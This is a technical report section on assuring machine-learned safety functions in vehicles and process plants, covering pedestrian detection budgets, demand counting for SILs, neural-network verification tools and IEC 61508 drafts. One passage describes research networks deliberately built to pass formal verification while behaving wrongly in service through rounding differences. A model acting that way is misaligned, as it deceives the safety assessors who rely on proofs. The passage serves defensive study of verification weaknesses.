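After release, the company collects field data and reviews the argument periodically. If it retrains the model, it has to validate and approve the new version before deploying it. Werling and colleagues describe a team that examines every emergency stop across the fleet around the clock and can switch off automated driving on a stretch of road where stops cluster.

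### Pedestrian detection from safety goal to residual error

The safety goal is that the car does not hit a pedestrian in its lane. At 60 km/h, the car travels 16.7 metres a second. If it takes one second to recognise the pedestrian and apply the brakes, then slows at 7 m/s², it stops in about 37 metres. Detecting the pedestrian at 50 metres therefore leaves a margin of 13 metres. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it needs 51 metres to stop, so detection at 50 metres is too late. The automated car in Werling and colleagues' example hands control back to the driver in rain.

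The next step is to decide how often the car may fail:

serious injuries per hour = pedestrian encounters per hour × P(car fails to stop) × P(serious injury, given the failure)

In an example with invented accident statistics, Werling and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in traffic jams at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries an hour. Suppose the company allots 1% of that rate to pedestrians in the lane, that the car meets one such pedestrian every 10,000 hours, and that every failure to stop causes a serious injury. The car can fail to stop in at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of these encounters, or about one in 67,000.

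Demonstrating this for a single camera and network would be very hard. Designers can instead use a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with a laser), give each its own network, and have the vehicle brake when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. If each channel misses with probability p and the misses are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p². Setting this equal to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ gives a p of 0.0022.

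Engineers can test the resulting requirement, which is that each channel must locate the pedestrian to within 1 metre by the time the car is 50 metres away, in all but one of about 450 representative encounters. They have to count encounters rather than single images. A network that misses 10% of images would miss six in a row only one time in a million if the misses were independent, but a person in dark clothing who is invisible in one image is probably invisible in the next.

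Suppose, as Werling and colleagues do, that the three channels miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test encounters. Because zero observed misses do not prove a zero probability, the researchers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimates become 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the probability that the vote fails is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

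The weakest channel exceeds its limit of 0.0022, but the combination stays within the vehicle's limit. The company could therefore give that channel a looser requirement and the others tighter ones. The residual risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ serious injuries an hour, or about one every 900 million hours. To reach the same estimate by testing the vote as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

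That saving depends on the two sensors failing independently. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. Suppose this happens in 1% of encounters, and each sensor then independently misses the pedestrian 10% of the time. Both miss in one encounter out of 10,000, which alone raises the residual risk to nearly seven times the budget. The 1,000 tests would probably not reveal this, since they would contain only 0.1 double misses on average. Independently written programs also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

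Werling and colleagues deal with this by varying conditions such as speed and the angle of an obstacle on a test track, and measuring how each affects every sensor. They combine the results in a statistical model and simulate many encounters. When they simulated another vehicle partly blocking the lane, they got 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries an hour, more than seven times the rate for human drivers from all causes together, mainly because the car approached too fast. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. Plants apply a similar limit when they keep a learning controller a minimum distance from a trip setting.

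### Independence inside the car

Vehicle engineers have two main tools for independence, and both are narrower than the separation of an SIS from the BPCS.

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one element cannot cause a failure in another. If an entertainment program shares a computer with pedestrian detection, engineers must prevent the program from overwriting the detector's memory or taking up its processor time. A similar rule applies to a plant that runs an extra function on its SIS logic solver. But freedom from interference addresses faults, so it does not prevent radar and lidar from missing the same pedestrian when neither has disturbed the other.

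A company can also split a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. Two ASIL B elements can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement by itself. A sensor channel that misses one pedestrian in 500 does not meet the requirement by itself, so the company has to develop every channel to the original level.

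Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of ISO 26262, because the vote also stops a software fault in one channel from affecting the car. They suggest numerically checking the combined effect of faults and misses, but concede that the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions. Until then, the strict rule seems sensible, because shared causes are hard to measure.

The closest vehicle equivalent to a separate SIS is the division of work in BMW's design. A comfort channel normally drives the car, and the sensor channels intervene only if it fails to keep a safe distance. The comfort channel can therefore be complex without carrying the main safety requirement, like a learning controller in a BPCS. But it shares its sensors and brakes with the channels that protect against its failure, whereas the heater's trip has its own flow sensor and shut-off valves and can perform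 the whole safety function alone.

### What a process plant can borrow

The published application most relevant to a plant is a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. The battery management system has to estimate the charge because nobody can measure it directly. A neural network can allow for temperature and ageing better than simple formulas, but a wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and a fire. Skoglund and colleagues added a supervisor that measures voltage and temperature with conventional logic and blocks the network's estimate when the battery approaches a dangerous condition.

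The researchers then assigned each known type of sensor failure, such as sticking at a plausible value or reading with a constant offset, to either the supervisor or the network. The supervisor's share falls under ISO 26262, and the network's under ISO/PAS 8800. This division works only if the assignment covers every way a sensor can fail. If the supervisor cannot catch a failure, the network must still meet part of the safety requirement. The researchers also fed the network disturbed sensor readings to see how it failed.

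A learned estimate of the heater's tube temperature would be a very similar case, because it would also use a few conventional sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. The following table applies the vehicle practices to it.

| Vehicle practice | Equivalent for the heater's temperature estimate | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Written dataset requirements | Minimum coverage of feedstocks, firing rates and fouled tubes | Yes |
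| A supervisor without a learned model | A conventional trip on low flow | Yes, and it can often do the whole job |
| An assurance argument | Reasons why the evidence supports the claimed risk reduction | Yes |
| Dangerous encounters on a test track | Overheating real tubes on purpose | Mostly in simulation |
| Monitoring across a fleet | Comparing estimates with tube inspections | Partly, because data are scarce |
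| Grading by ASIL | A SIL from the LOPA | No |

The shortage of data is the greatest obstacle. If 10,000 cars each drive themselves for 400 hours a year, together they meet about 400 pedestrians a year at the rate assumed above. A heater with 0.1 demands a year would take 4,000 years to reach 400 demands. Plants could pool their records, but heaters differ more from each other than cars of the same model do.

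An ASIL is not equivalent to a SIL. Engineers determine an ASIL from how often a situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and how well a driver or other road users can prevent it. They determine a SIL from the risk reduction a function must provide. An operator with 20 minutes to respond to an alarm is not comparable to a driver with one second, and the LOPA already credits the operator separately. A supplier's claim that a model meets ASIL B therefore does not show that it is suitable for a SIL 2 trip.

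Carmakers can also justify automated driving by showing that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers. A plant has no such benchmark for a learned trip, because the alternative is usually a conventional trip, which is simpler and may already be good enough.

### Criticisms and the planned revision

Werling and colleagues use ISO/PAS 8800 to develop their learned components but object that it starts too late. Developers are supposed to receive measurable performance targets from the earlier vehicle analysis, but that analysis does not reliably provide them for highly automated cars. In the pedestrian example, most of the difficult work is deriving the limit of one miss in 450 encounters from the safety goal, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the first part of that derivation.

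They also note that the recommended methods do not vary with the ASIL, so a developer cannot tell how much more evidence an ASIL D function needs than an ASIL B one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has the same gap for SILs. BMW's experience does little to fill it, because Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot is performing as expected on the road but give no figures.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the vehicle standards it compares, but concludes that the standards together do not cover every weakness of neural networks. Some researchers are trying to fill in the technical detail. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), for example, proposes a monitor that checks a network's behaviour against formal rules while the car is driving and keeps records that an assessor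 can trace back to the safety goals.

ISO is already preparing to replace the 2024 edition, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. Proposals of the same date would have reissued it as a publicly available specification in two parts, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements (ISO, 2026). ISO received a proposal for a full International Standard on 3 March, abandoned the proposal for the second part on 16 March, and has since abandoned the first part as well.

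The new projects are ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. ISO registered both in its work programme on 7 October 2026 at stage 20.00, before the committee draft stage. Most of the new standards on ISO's February list have a development time of 36 months. On that schedule, both parts would be published in about 2029. The 2024 edition remains current until then.

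Part 2 will contain requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. The German standards body DIN also lists two companion reports, begun in June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) should provide worked examples. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) could be more useful to process engineers, who need ways to measure a model's performance more than they need more camera examples.

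## What evidence a learned safety function would need

Cars need learned safety functions because nobody can write a rule that recognises every pedestrian, and some hazards in process plants are similarly hard to define. When a reactor's cooling is slowly failing, the temperature may be only 2°C above normal, far below its trip setting. If the cooling valve is already fully open and the temperature is rising faster each minute, the reaction may be about to run away even though no reading has crossed a limit. Similarly, a camera can show a plume of gas before the gas reaches any detector, but engineers can't write a rule that identifies a leak from the pixels.

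Makers of fire and gas detectors have the most concrete argument for learning. Gas escaping under pressure gives off ultrasound, and so do many machines. A conventional detector raises the alarm when the sound passes a threshold. In a noisy area engineers have to set that threshold high, so the detector misses distant leaks. General Monitors' *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) describes a detector with a neural network trained on recordings of leaks and industrial noise to distinguish between them. Users can switch the detector between the network and a plain threshold, according to its Gassonic manual. The specification on ManualsHive lists its range in each mode for a leak of 0.1 kg a second.

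| Background noise | Range with a threshold | Longest range with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | 7 m | 17 m |
| High | 12 m | 17 m |
| Medium | 18 m | 28 m |
| Low | 24 m | 28 m |

In the noisiest areas, the network covers almost six times as much ground as the threshold, but the 28-metre range requires a special setting. With the default setting, the network reaches only 17 metres even in a quiet area, where the threshold has a longer range. These figures come from the manufacturer and do not measure how often the network misses a leak within range.

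Learned models might also give earlier warning. In Honeywell's pilot projects, the reported predictions came 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. A prediction that comes most of the time is useful to an operator, but a safety function has to act nearly every time, and somebody has to show that it does.

### How many demands it takes

Let p be the probability that a learned trip fails on a demand. If the demands are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.01, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%. A company that has seen 299 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. In general, it needs:

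n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| PFD to demonstrate | SIL reached | Demands without a failure | Plant-years at one demand a year | Years for 100 identical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1 | 29 | 29 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.01 | 2 | 299 | 299 | 3 |
| Below 0.001 | 3 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 30 |
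| Below 0.0001 | 4 | 29,956 | 29,956 | 300 |

At the fired heater's original rate of 0.1 demands a year, all these times are ten times longer. To show a PFD below 0.01, the company needs 299 demands with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

Conventional trips almost never have 299 recorded demands, but they have other evidence to support them. Engineers can read a trip's logic and check it against the specification, and they can estimate its valve's failure rate from thousands of similar valves. A trained model offers neither kind of evidence, so its safety case has to rely much more on recorded demands.

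Only real demands count towards the total. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) illustrates this with a network that recognises stop signs. To estimate how often it misses one, testers use only images that contain a stop sign. In the paper's example, they must find fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 such images. On the heater, a year of normal running produces half a million minutes of data but perhaps no overheating, so it provides almost no evidence about missed trips.

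Independence is the harder assumption to defend. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) uses the same simple model, in which every run has an equal chance of failure, partly for convenience. If 299 demands on the heater all came from the same faulty pump, they would be closer to one demand repeated 299 times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor suspects this. In that case, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, because it also makes it more likely that the tests were repeating each other. The exception is software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as the software in some nuclear protection systems, but few people would argue that a neural network might be faultless.

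Bayesian methods, which start from what an assessor believed before testing, can require more or fewer tests than the simple formula. The examples in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) require between 46,861 and 51,882 failure-free demands for a bound of 10⁻⁴, where the simple formula gives 29,956. The estimate that Werling and colleagues use for cars starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 99 successes, the average failure probability under this estimate is below 0.01. A LOPA works with average probabilities, so there is a case for using this figure. But 99 successes rule out only failure probabilities above about 3% with 95% confidence, and a company that relies on the average for many such trips will sometimes be badly wrong.

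*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that enough images can ever be collected for safety-critical classifiers, and notes that one failure in 10⁸ images is still too many where the limit is one in 10⁹. This argument is persuasive for aircraft and cars, but a SIL 1 trip needs only 29 successful demands, which a group of similar plants could collect in a few years. A large fleet could conceivably collect enough for SIL 2, but SIL 3 cannot be demonstrated by counting demands.

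### Simulated demands

A simulator can produce 2,995 upsets in an afternoon, but only of the kinds somebody built into it. Suppose 5% of real overheating events come from causes the simulator leaves out, such as a flame touching one tube, and the model misses half of these. The model's true PFD is then at least 0.025, even if it passes a million simulated tests.

In the worst case, the model misses every event that the simulator cannot reproduce. To claim a PFD below 0.01 on simulated evidence, the company therefore has to show that the simulator covers more than 99% of real demands. Showing this by counting would take 299 real demands, all within the simulator's range, but the simulator was supposed to replace that evidence. The company can reduce that number only with engineering arguments, for example that a hazard study has found every way the heater can overheat and that the simulator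 reproduces each one accurately.

Tests on the model alone also leave out the hardware. The heater's existing sensor, logic solver and valves have a PFD of 0.0044. If a learned trip used similar hardware, the model could add only about 0.0056 before the function fell out of SIL 2. Showing that the model stays within that limit takes about 530 simulated demands instead of 299.

### Retraining and the count

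Because retraining produces a different model, the count of demands met starts again at zero. If a company retrains every month and the trip meets one demand a year, about 92% of versions will leave service without meeting a demand. More data does not necessarily help, because another year of a heater's records mostly covers normal operation. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continued learning can overemphasise common conditions and overlook extreme but critical ones.

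Testers also tend to restart the count after a failure, fixing the fault and beginning again as if the earlier demands had never happened. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* questions whether this is as cautious as it seems. The failure is evidence about the development process, and restarting the count discards it.

### False trips

A learned trip must also not activate when nothing is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates the probabilities of missed detections and false alarms separately, and a plant should do the same because evidence about them accumulates at very different rates.

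If the heater's model makes one decision a second, it makes about 31.5 million a year, and one false trip per million decisions would shut the heater down about 32 times a year. One odd condition would cause many wrong decisions in a row, so engineers should count episodes rather than individual decisions. Normal operation steadily supplies evidence about false trips, but no comparable evidence is available for missed trips. Thirty heater-years without a false trip are enough to show a false-trip rate below 0.1 a year.

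### Proving properties of small networks

Tests sample only some inputs, so researchers have built tools to prove that a model's output has a chosen property for every input within ranges the user sets. For the heater, a user might try to prove that the estimated tube temperature exceeds 560°C whenever the flow is below 60 tonnes an hour and the firing rate is above 70%.

The tool then works through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. If a neuron computes 3a − 2b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its output lies between 1 and 6. The tool uses these ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. They tend to be too wide, because the simplest calculation ignores when two neurons depend on the same reading. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the input range in two and checks each half.

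Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 such tools.

| Task | Networks | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice that prevents aircraft collisions | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | All 186 properties |
| Safety of a controlled process in every state | 2 to 6 inputs, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | All 12 |
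| Classifying slightly altered photographs | Up to 19 convolutional layers | 80% |
| A deliberately hard set of image networks | 7-layer convolutional networks | 63% |

Three tools settled every aircraft property in under two minutes per property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first tried these properties, some took days and others never finished. The 12 control tasks are even closer to a process plant. Each network combines a controller, a model of the process and a learned safety certificate, and the tool has to show that the process stays within its constraints from every certified state. These tools should easily be able to verify a heater model with a dozen slow readings and a few hundred neurons.

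Image networks are harder to verify. Developers can train them to make proofs easier, but the networks lose accuracy. One network in the hard set classifies 57% of its images correctly under normal conditions, but the tools could prove for only 35% that the classification is correct and stays the same under small changes. Such a proof also covers only small changes to a stored image, so it does not cover the next leak, which will look different.

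For the heater, the difficulty is choosing a property to check. The company wants to know that the estimate is high whenever the metal is hot, but the metal's temperature is not an input, so no tool can check this without a physical model of the heater. Some useful properties can be checked without such a model. For example, Ladner and colleagues include networks from Collins Aerospace that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, with the requirement that the prediction moves in the right direction when a reading changes. On the heater, engineers could prove that less flow never lowers the estimated temperature. One successful test at 60 tonnes an hour would then cover every lower flow at the same settings.

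Proof might also preserve some of the evidence when a network is retrained. The competition's new specification language can describe two networks at once, so a company could in principle prove that the new version's estimate is never more than 2°C below the old one's, and keep the old version's record with a 2°C margin.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) raises the most serious objection. Verification tools prove statements about a network calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, and in double precision it gives 1. The order of additions can also change the result, and on parallel hardware that order can vary from run to run. The researchers built networks that detect such differences and behave normally in the proof but wrongly in service, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the problem.

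These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding would probably shift a temperature estimate by far less than a degree, which a small margin covers. But if a plant buys its model from a supplier, the proof alone can't rule out tampering. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to avoid the problem, because its rounding error has a known limit. A small network on a logic solver could use it and always run the operations in the same order.

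The verification tools also contain errors. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong result or reported a counterexample without supplying it, including the overall winner, which did so once. The organisers want the tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a company should repeat an important proof with a tool built on a different method.

### Recognising unfamiliar readings

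In ISO/IEC TR 5469's backup architecture, a monitor can shut the heater down when readings look unfamiliar, and its false-alarm rate can be bounded mathematically. Engineers can score each set of readings by its distance from the training data and set the limit at the highest score in n fresh records of normal operation. If the next record comes from the same conditions, the chance that its score exceeds the limit is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the model. With one record a minute for a year, that works out to at most about one false alarm a year, although the true figure could be rather different because neighbouring minutes are so alike.

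The guarantee covers only false alarms. There is no equivalent guarantee for dangerous readings that the monitor accepts, because nobody has a representative sample of events that have not happened yet. Even the false-alarm guarantee can stop holding when conditions change, as the margins in the drone experiments did under a different controller.

A transmitter stuck at a normal value also produces familiar readings, so the monitor passes them on and the model uses them. Real overheating usually produces unfamiliar readings, so the monitor would trip the heater before anyone needed the model's estimate. The model would then contribute only in familiar conditions, where the heater seldom overheats. In that case, the company should ask whether the monitor is the real safety function and, if so, specify and test it as one.

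### Several models and a vote

If three models each miss 1% of demands independently, a two-out-of-three vote misses about 0.03%, an improvement of more than thirtyfold. If 20% of each model's misses come from causes that defeat all three, the vote misses 0.22% and the improvement is less than fivefold.

The experiments with programs, beginning with Knight and Leveson's, suggest that the lower figure is more realistic for networks trained on the same records. Models are more likely to fail separately if they use different physical evidence, for example if one uses flow and firing rate and another uses infrared images of the tubes.

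*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists redundant models among five ways to fit machine learning into functional safety. It cites a clause in IEC 61508 for its safety monitor, but only the vehicle standard ISO 26262 for redundant models, so a plant assessor would have little basis for accepting them. Without evidence that the models are independent, the company has to test their combined vote as a whole, and showing a PFD below 0.001 again takes 2,995 demands.

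A plant could also trip when any one of the three models detects danger. That reduces misses further, but the plant then gets the false trips of all three.

### Turning a model into a rule

Engineers can also use a learned model to find a rule and then leave the model out of the plant. Suppose a study of the heater's network shows that nearly all its decisions depend on the ratio of firing rate to flow, which is roughly the heat each tonne of liquid must absorb. The engineers can program a trip on that ratio with one division and one comparison. They can check the limit against a heat balance, write it into the specification and validate the trip like any other. They no longer need the 299 demands because they can inspect the rule's logic directly.

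*Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns logical rules directly, so there is no network to interpret. The paper is a feasibility study on ethylene oxidation, a sensible choice because burning ethylene completely releases much more heat than the intended reaction. The researchers believe they are the first to use this kind of learning to classify failures in chemical process safety, though hand-written expert systems for the purpose date from the 1980s.

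This falls far short of a record of missed and false trips in a running plant. According to the study, data on real process failures are hard to obtain and sparse even when available. Flehmig and colleagues likewise measured their hydrogen forecaster's error in concentration rather than missed trips.

A short rule derived from a network may miss events that the network catches. If the network catches 95 of 100 test events and the rule catches 90, someone has to examine the five that only the network caught and decide whether another conventional trip could catch them. For sound and images, a short rule may not exist. Where one does, deriving it is the best use of learning in a safety function, because the resulting function is conventional.

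### What existing certificates cover

Certified safety devices have used learned models since at least 2009. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) describes a detector that uses a neural network to distinguish flames from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares the FL4000H fit for use up to SIL 3 as a single device in low-demand service. The certificate dates from April 2009, and its latest supplement from May 2024. It covers only the analog output and assumes a proof test every 90 days, a four-hour repair time, and installation and operation according to the safety manual.

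The certified PFD is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The published failure rates show where it comes from. Undetected dangerous failures occur at 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, and 90 days is 2,160 hours. Detected ones occur at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and leave the detector out of action for four hours each:

1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 2,160 / 2 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

The 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ figure covers only equipment failures, not flames that the network fails to recognise. General Monitors calls the assessment a failure rate prediction, and its manual gives no rate of missed flames. The detector's self-tests check for internal faults and a dirty window, so they would not reveal a misjudged flame. To demonstrate the same figure for the complete function by counting missed fires, the company would need about 125,000 fires without a miss.

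This doesn't make the detector unsafe or the certificate wrong. FM Approvals also certified compliance with Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. The standard treats software errors as systematic and gives them no failure rate. But a plant that uses 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in a calculation should not treat it as the probability that the detector misses a fire.

Gassonic lists IEC 61508 among the certifications for its ultrasonic leak detector as a whole, but the detector has one mode that uses a neural network and one that doesn't. A buyer should ask for the certificate and check that it covers the mode the plant will use.

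Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate to EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a danger zone. The Brno Region confirms, in material promoting local companies, that a neural network analyses the pictures. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, describes the sensor as a virtual fence around machines, which slow down or stop when someone crosses it. Invanta calls NeuraSafe the first certified camera sensor of its kind, but its announcement does not give the test results or the conditions of the certificate.

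Machine guarding is a favourable place to start because people enter danger zones often, so evidence accumulates faster than it ever could for a heater trip. At ten entries a day, one machine supplies 299 demands in a month. But the target is stricter, since SIL 1 in frequent use requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If every missed entry counts as a dangerous failure, the sensor may miss no more than one entry in about 42,000, and demonstrating that takes about 125,000 entries. Collecting them would take one machine 34 years, or 100 machines four months.

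Assessors have not agreed on a method. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless trains, concluded that the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI fulfils a SIL. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute, writes that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI person detection out of safety-critical use. This is hard to reconcile with Invanta's certificate unless the obstacles apply only above SIL 1. Certification bodies are meanwhile developing their own schemes. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) combines risk-based minimum requirements with statistical tests on independent data, so its scheme at least requires the number that is missing from the flame detector's certificate.

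### Adding a learned trip or replacing a conventional one

Suppose the heater loses flow 0.1 times a year, and a flame touches and overheats one tube during normal flow 0.02 times a year. The conventional low-flow trip has a PFD of 0.0044 for loss of flow and cannot detect the hot tube. A learned trip might stop 95% of the flow losses and 80% of the hot tubes. The table gives the number of upsets a year that no trip stops. It does not credit the added trip for loss of flow.

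| Arrangement | If the model works as hoped | If the model detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trip alone | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Learned trip added | 0.0044 | 0.020 |
| Learned trip replaces the conventional one | 0.009 | 0.12 |

If the model works as hoped, even replacing the conventional trip with it makes the plant safer, because the model also covers a hazard that previously had no protection. This is the best argument for learned safety functions, and it holds even if the model is no better than a flow switch at detecting flow loss. But if the model fails, replacement makes the plant six times worse, and the company needs 59 successful demands just to show that the model stops 95% of flow losses. Adding the model alongside the conventional trip leaves the plant no worse protected than before, so the company can do this while it still has little evidence that the model works.

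That protection lasts only if the learned trip cannot block the conventional one. In the flame detector, the network decides whether radiation is from a flame, so a mistake by the network can prevent an alarm. A plant with the ultrasonic detector could avoid this by installing one unit in threshold mode and another in network mode, and responding to an alarm from either. The threshold unit would still detect leaks within 7 metres in the loudest areas, and the network unit would extend the range to 17 metres.

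A company that adds a learned trip to a conventional one can also start using it as a partial replacement without noticing. If the company tests the conventional trip every two years instead of every year because it has the learned one, it is relying on a model it has not demonstrated. The same is true if it claims a risk reduction of 10 for the learned trip in the LOPA before it has tested the trip on at least 29 representative demands and checked for shared sensors and valves.

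Adding a learned trip to the conventional one also adds false trips, and staff who see two or three a year may start to bypass the learned trip or the whole panel. Engineers could first measure the false trip rate in a trial with the model disconnected from the valves. For a year or more, the model would record when it would have tripped, and engineers would compare those records with what the heater and the conventional trip did. Across a group of heaters, they would learn the false trip rate within a few years. The same records would start the count of real demands, provided that nobody retrains the model in the meantime.

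## How binding rules and official advice are changing

A company that has recorded how well a machine-learned trip performs must still persuade an assessor, who works from standards and law. IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which barely mentions artificial intelligence, with a third edition that sorts AI software into classes. Regulators have also taken positions, ranging from advice against using language models in safety decisions to general duties that apply to any technology.

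### A narrow entry in the 2010 edition

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists software techniques and rates each one at every safety integrity level (SIL). Table A.2, on software architecture, rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *AI at work* (2021) describes the technique's status at SIL 1 as "neither recommended nor not recommended".

A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

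The entry is also narrower than its first two words suggest. The neighbouring rows list ways for a safety system to cope with its own faults, such as retrying a failed operation or rearranging itself after a fault (dynamic reconfiguration). On the fired heater, the entry would apply to a program that detected a failed flow transmitter in the trip and rebuilt the logic to use another sensor. A network with fixed parameters that estimates tube temperature in normal service does not correct faults in this way. Braband and Schäbe (2020), of Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, draw the same distinction in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI built into a control system is a feature of it and not a reaction to its faults.

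Part 7 of the standard describes the technique favourably. It states that AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction and maintenance very efficiently, because developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That describes a rule-based expert system. Engineers usually train a neural network because they have no such specification. The committee probably did not have trained models in mind when it wrote either passage.

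Other readers take the entry more broadly. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats it as a recommendation against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a chapter for university students, concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all. Both rely on Table C.2, which links software techniques to the properties a safety program should have. Lundteigen explains why four of them are hard to achieve with a trained model:

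- **Correctness against the specification.** The training data only imply what the model should do, so the specification is vaguer than for a conventional trip.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Reviewers cannot check a trained model line by line.
- **Simplicity.** The model's workings are not transparent enough for full verification.
- **Predictability.** The model may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines over time.

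*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Like the narrow reading, it links the table entry to dynamic reconfiguration, but it argues that current standards also rule out safety requirements that allow for an explicit probability of failure.

The narrow reading fits the row's wording better. The broad reading fairly describes the practical difficulty, because deleting the row would not help anyone show that a network has the four properties. But the 2010 edition has not worked as a complete ban, since FM Approvals has certified a flame detector with a neural network to IEC 61508, including its software part, for use up to SIL 3.

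In 2022, KAN found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plan to add any in the revision. The committee has since added some, mostly references to other documents.

### What the drafts of the third edition admit

In February 2025, IEC circulated drafts of the third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* for voting. The draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) adds definitions of "software technology classes". The other parts relate these classes to the term "artificial intelligence" and refer to ISO/IEC TR 5469. In that report, Class I means that existing standards are enough, Class II means that additional methods can fill the gap, and Class III means that no known method can.

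The drafts of IEC 61508 Parts 1 and 3 differ in which classes they cover. BSI, the British standards body, published the scope of each for comment in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*.

| | Draft of Part 1 (general requirements) | Draft of Part 3 (software) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Applies | Applies |
| Class II | Applies in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Applies |
| Class III | Not included | Applies |
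| Role of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Additional requirements for class II | Further details |

Taken literally, Part 3 would cover software that Part 1 leaves out and that nobody knows how to verify. This looks like a drafting error. The full text of Part 3 (IEC, 2025) lists class I on one line and classes II and III on the next, which would be pointless if all three were treated alike. Parts 1 and 3 also cite different clause numbers for the definitions. Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, but clause 3.2.17 in the draft of Part 4 defines a way of checking software tools, so the numbers in Part 1 seem to be off by one. If the wording is intentional, it may mean that class III software must follow Part 3 as far as it can, but that doing so isn't enough to make it acceptable.

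Under a note in Part 1, a SIL can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The computer running the heater's temperature network could therefore have a SIL for its circuits even if the network were class III. A buyer could easily mistake this for a SIL covering the whole function. The flame detector's certified probability of failure on demand (PFD) could be misread in the same way, because it covers equipment failures but not flames the network misses.

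The status of ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unclear. The scope of Part 1 calls the specification's contents "additional requirements". But the foreword to the full draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), mentions references to external guidance, and the draft doesn't list the specification among its normative references. A developer could therefore argue that following the specification is optional. An assessor would have good reason to disagree, because the scope allows class II only in combination with it.

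The quality of that specification matters greatly because the introduction to IEC 61508 lets a company consider its target failure measure achieved if it has met all the requirements, even though nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. Decades of experience support this principle for conventional software. Under the same principle, a company could claim a PFD below 0.01 for a class II network by following the prescribed methods, without the 299 successful demands that would demonstrate the figure directly. The strength of that claim would depend on the evidence that the methods work.

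### Changes that affect AI without naming it

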